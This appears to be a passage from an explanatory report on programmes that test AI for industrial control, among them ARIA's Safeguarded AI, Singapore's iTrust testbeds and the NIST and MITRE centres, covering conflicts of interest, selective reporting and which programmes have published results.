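Under the original plan, some teams would develop the language and tools for the models and proofs, others would train AI to produce them, and a third group would try the results in fields such as energy and telecommunications. ARIA had reserved £18 million for a new organisation to do the AI training. In 2025 it dropped plans for the organisation, because general-purpose AI was improving so fast that a specialised effort looked unnecessary, and shifted its focus towards the tools.

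That was probably the right decision, given how quickly two researchers built a leading neural-network verification tool with AI. But better AI mainly makes proofs easier to write. Someone still has to check whether the model matches the real grid, which takes measurements and experiments on equipment that ARIA doesn't own. For a plant owner, the trials with industry are therefore the most important part of the programme.

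ARIA has no product to sell, and an independent program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. It is harder for outsiders to check the choice of model and safety statement, because the same teams generally develop and test the methods.

### Singapore's iTrust

iTrust is the oldest programme in the table apart from the American laboratories. The Singapore University of Technology and Design set it up in 2012 with support from the country's Ministry of Defence. Besides the SWaT and WADI water testbeds, it has a small electricity network called EPIC that can supply power to both of them. Researchers can use the three together to study how a power failure spreads to water treatment and then to distribution, which no recording from a single plant could show.

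iTrust shares its recordings with researchers who ask for them, and outside teams take part in its attack exercises. The university isn't a vendor, although its own researchers also develop detectors and test them on its equipment. Sharing the data reduces this conflict of interest. Most of the known flaws in the SWaT recording came to light because people elsewhere could examine it. If iTrust had published only detection scores, the scores would have looked fine.

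### Can a programme that promotes AI find its faults?

Critics of the adoption programmes worry that the goal of promoting AI will bias what staff look for. NIST's centres exist to "drive the development and adoption" of AI tools and have two years to show results. This could distort the findings even if nobody hides anything. Suppose ten plants try an agent, four give up because it keeps interrupting production, and the final report covers only the six that finished. Staff could truthfully write that every completed trial succeeded, even though the agent failed at four of the ten plants.

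Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that there is a "dearth" of safety and assurance testing because most tests measure a model's performance. Reese works for a company that stress-tests AI and would profit from more safety testing, but the PLC benchmarks support his complaint. Most of them report how often a program works, and few report how often it does something dangerous.

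Industrial AI cannot be tested without industry's cooperation, because a refinery's owner controls access to the refinery and the supplier controls access to the model. An outside laboratory that antagonised both would have to go back to simulated tanks and recordings from 2015. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio complains in CyberScoop that such centres are too often "built by technologists for technologists", without the people who run power grids and water systems. Those operators have the strongest reason to look for faults, because they get the blame when something breaks.

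Promoters of AI also need to know about its faults. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that AI is much less reliable than the components engineers are used to, and that without progress on this it will do well in demonstrations but seldom reach real use. If so, a centre that ignored reliability could miss its adoption targets too. The argument applies best to faults that appear quickly, such as an agent that disconnects healthy pumps every day. A fault that causes one serious accident in 20 years won't slow adoption during a two-year project, so a centre that cares only about adoption could miss the fault and still meet its targets.

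The need for industry's equipment justifies giving companies a part in the tests, but not letting them, or an agency that has promised a tenfold increase, decide which results to publish. The plant owner can provide the equipment and the supplier the AI, while a third party sets the pass marks beforehand, counts the plants that drop out and publishes the results after a fixed period for repairs. A university or a foreign institute would be more convincing in this role than NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The laboratory has drafted a framework for evaluating AI systems and NIST describes it as a "neutral convener", but NIST also pays for the MITRE centres.

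### Who has published test results

By December 2026, the programmes with the most funding for industrial AI had published the least about how well the technology works. The table covers results that anyone can read or request.

| Programme | Published results | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| iTrust | Many | Recordings, papers and exercises from small water and power plants |
| Energy Department laboratories | Some | Grid and controller experiments, while many product tests stay confidential |
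| CAISI | Some | AI models and agents, without industrial equipment |
| Safeguarded AI | Papers and software | Mathematical methods more than performance in a plant |
| AI-MATTERS | Mostly customer stories | Individual products, while full test reports normally belong to the customer |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Few | Mainly guidance based on the early pilots |
| MITRE centres | None widely known | The two projects began in 2026 |
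| AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute | None | NIST hasn't announced a winner |

It is too early to blame the MITRE centres, whose projects have more than a year to run, but they could publish their starting figures and pass marks now, before they know the results. AI-MATTERS has had almost four years and could release anonymous totals, such as how many products failed their first test and why, without revealing any customer's secrets.

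None of these programmes is known to have published a controlled trial of closed-loop AI in a working plant, so a waterworks comparing two optimisers has to rely on the suppliers' figures or run its own trial.
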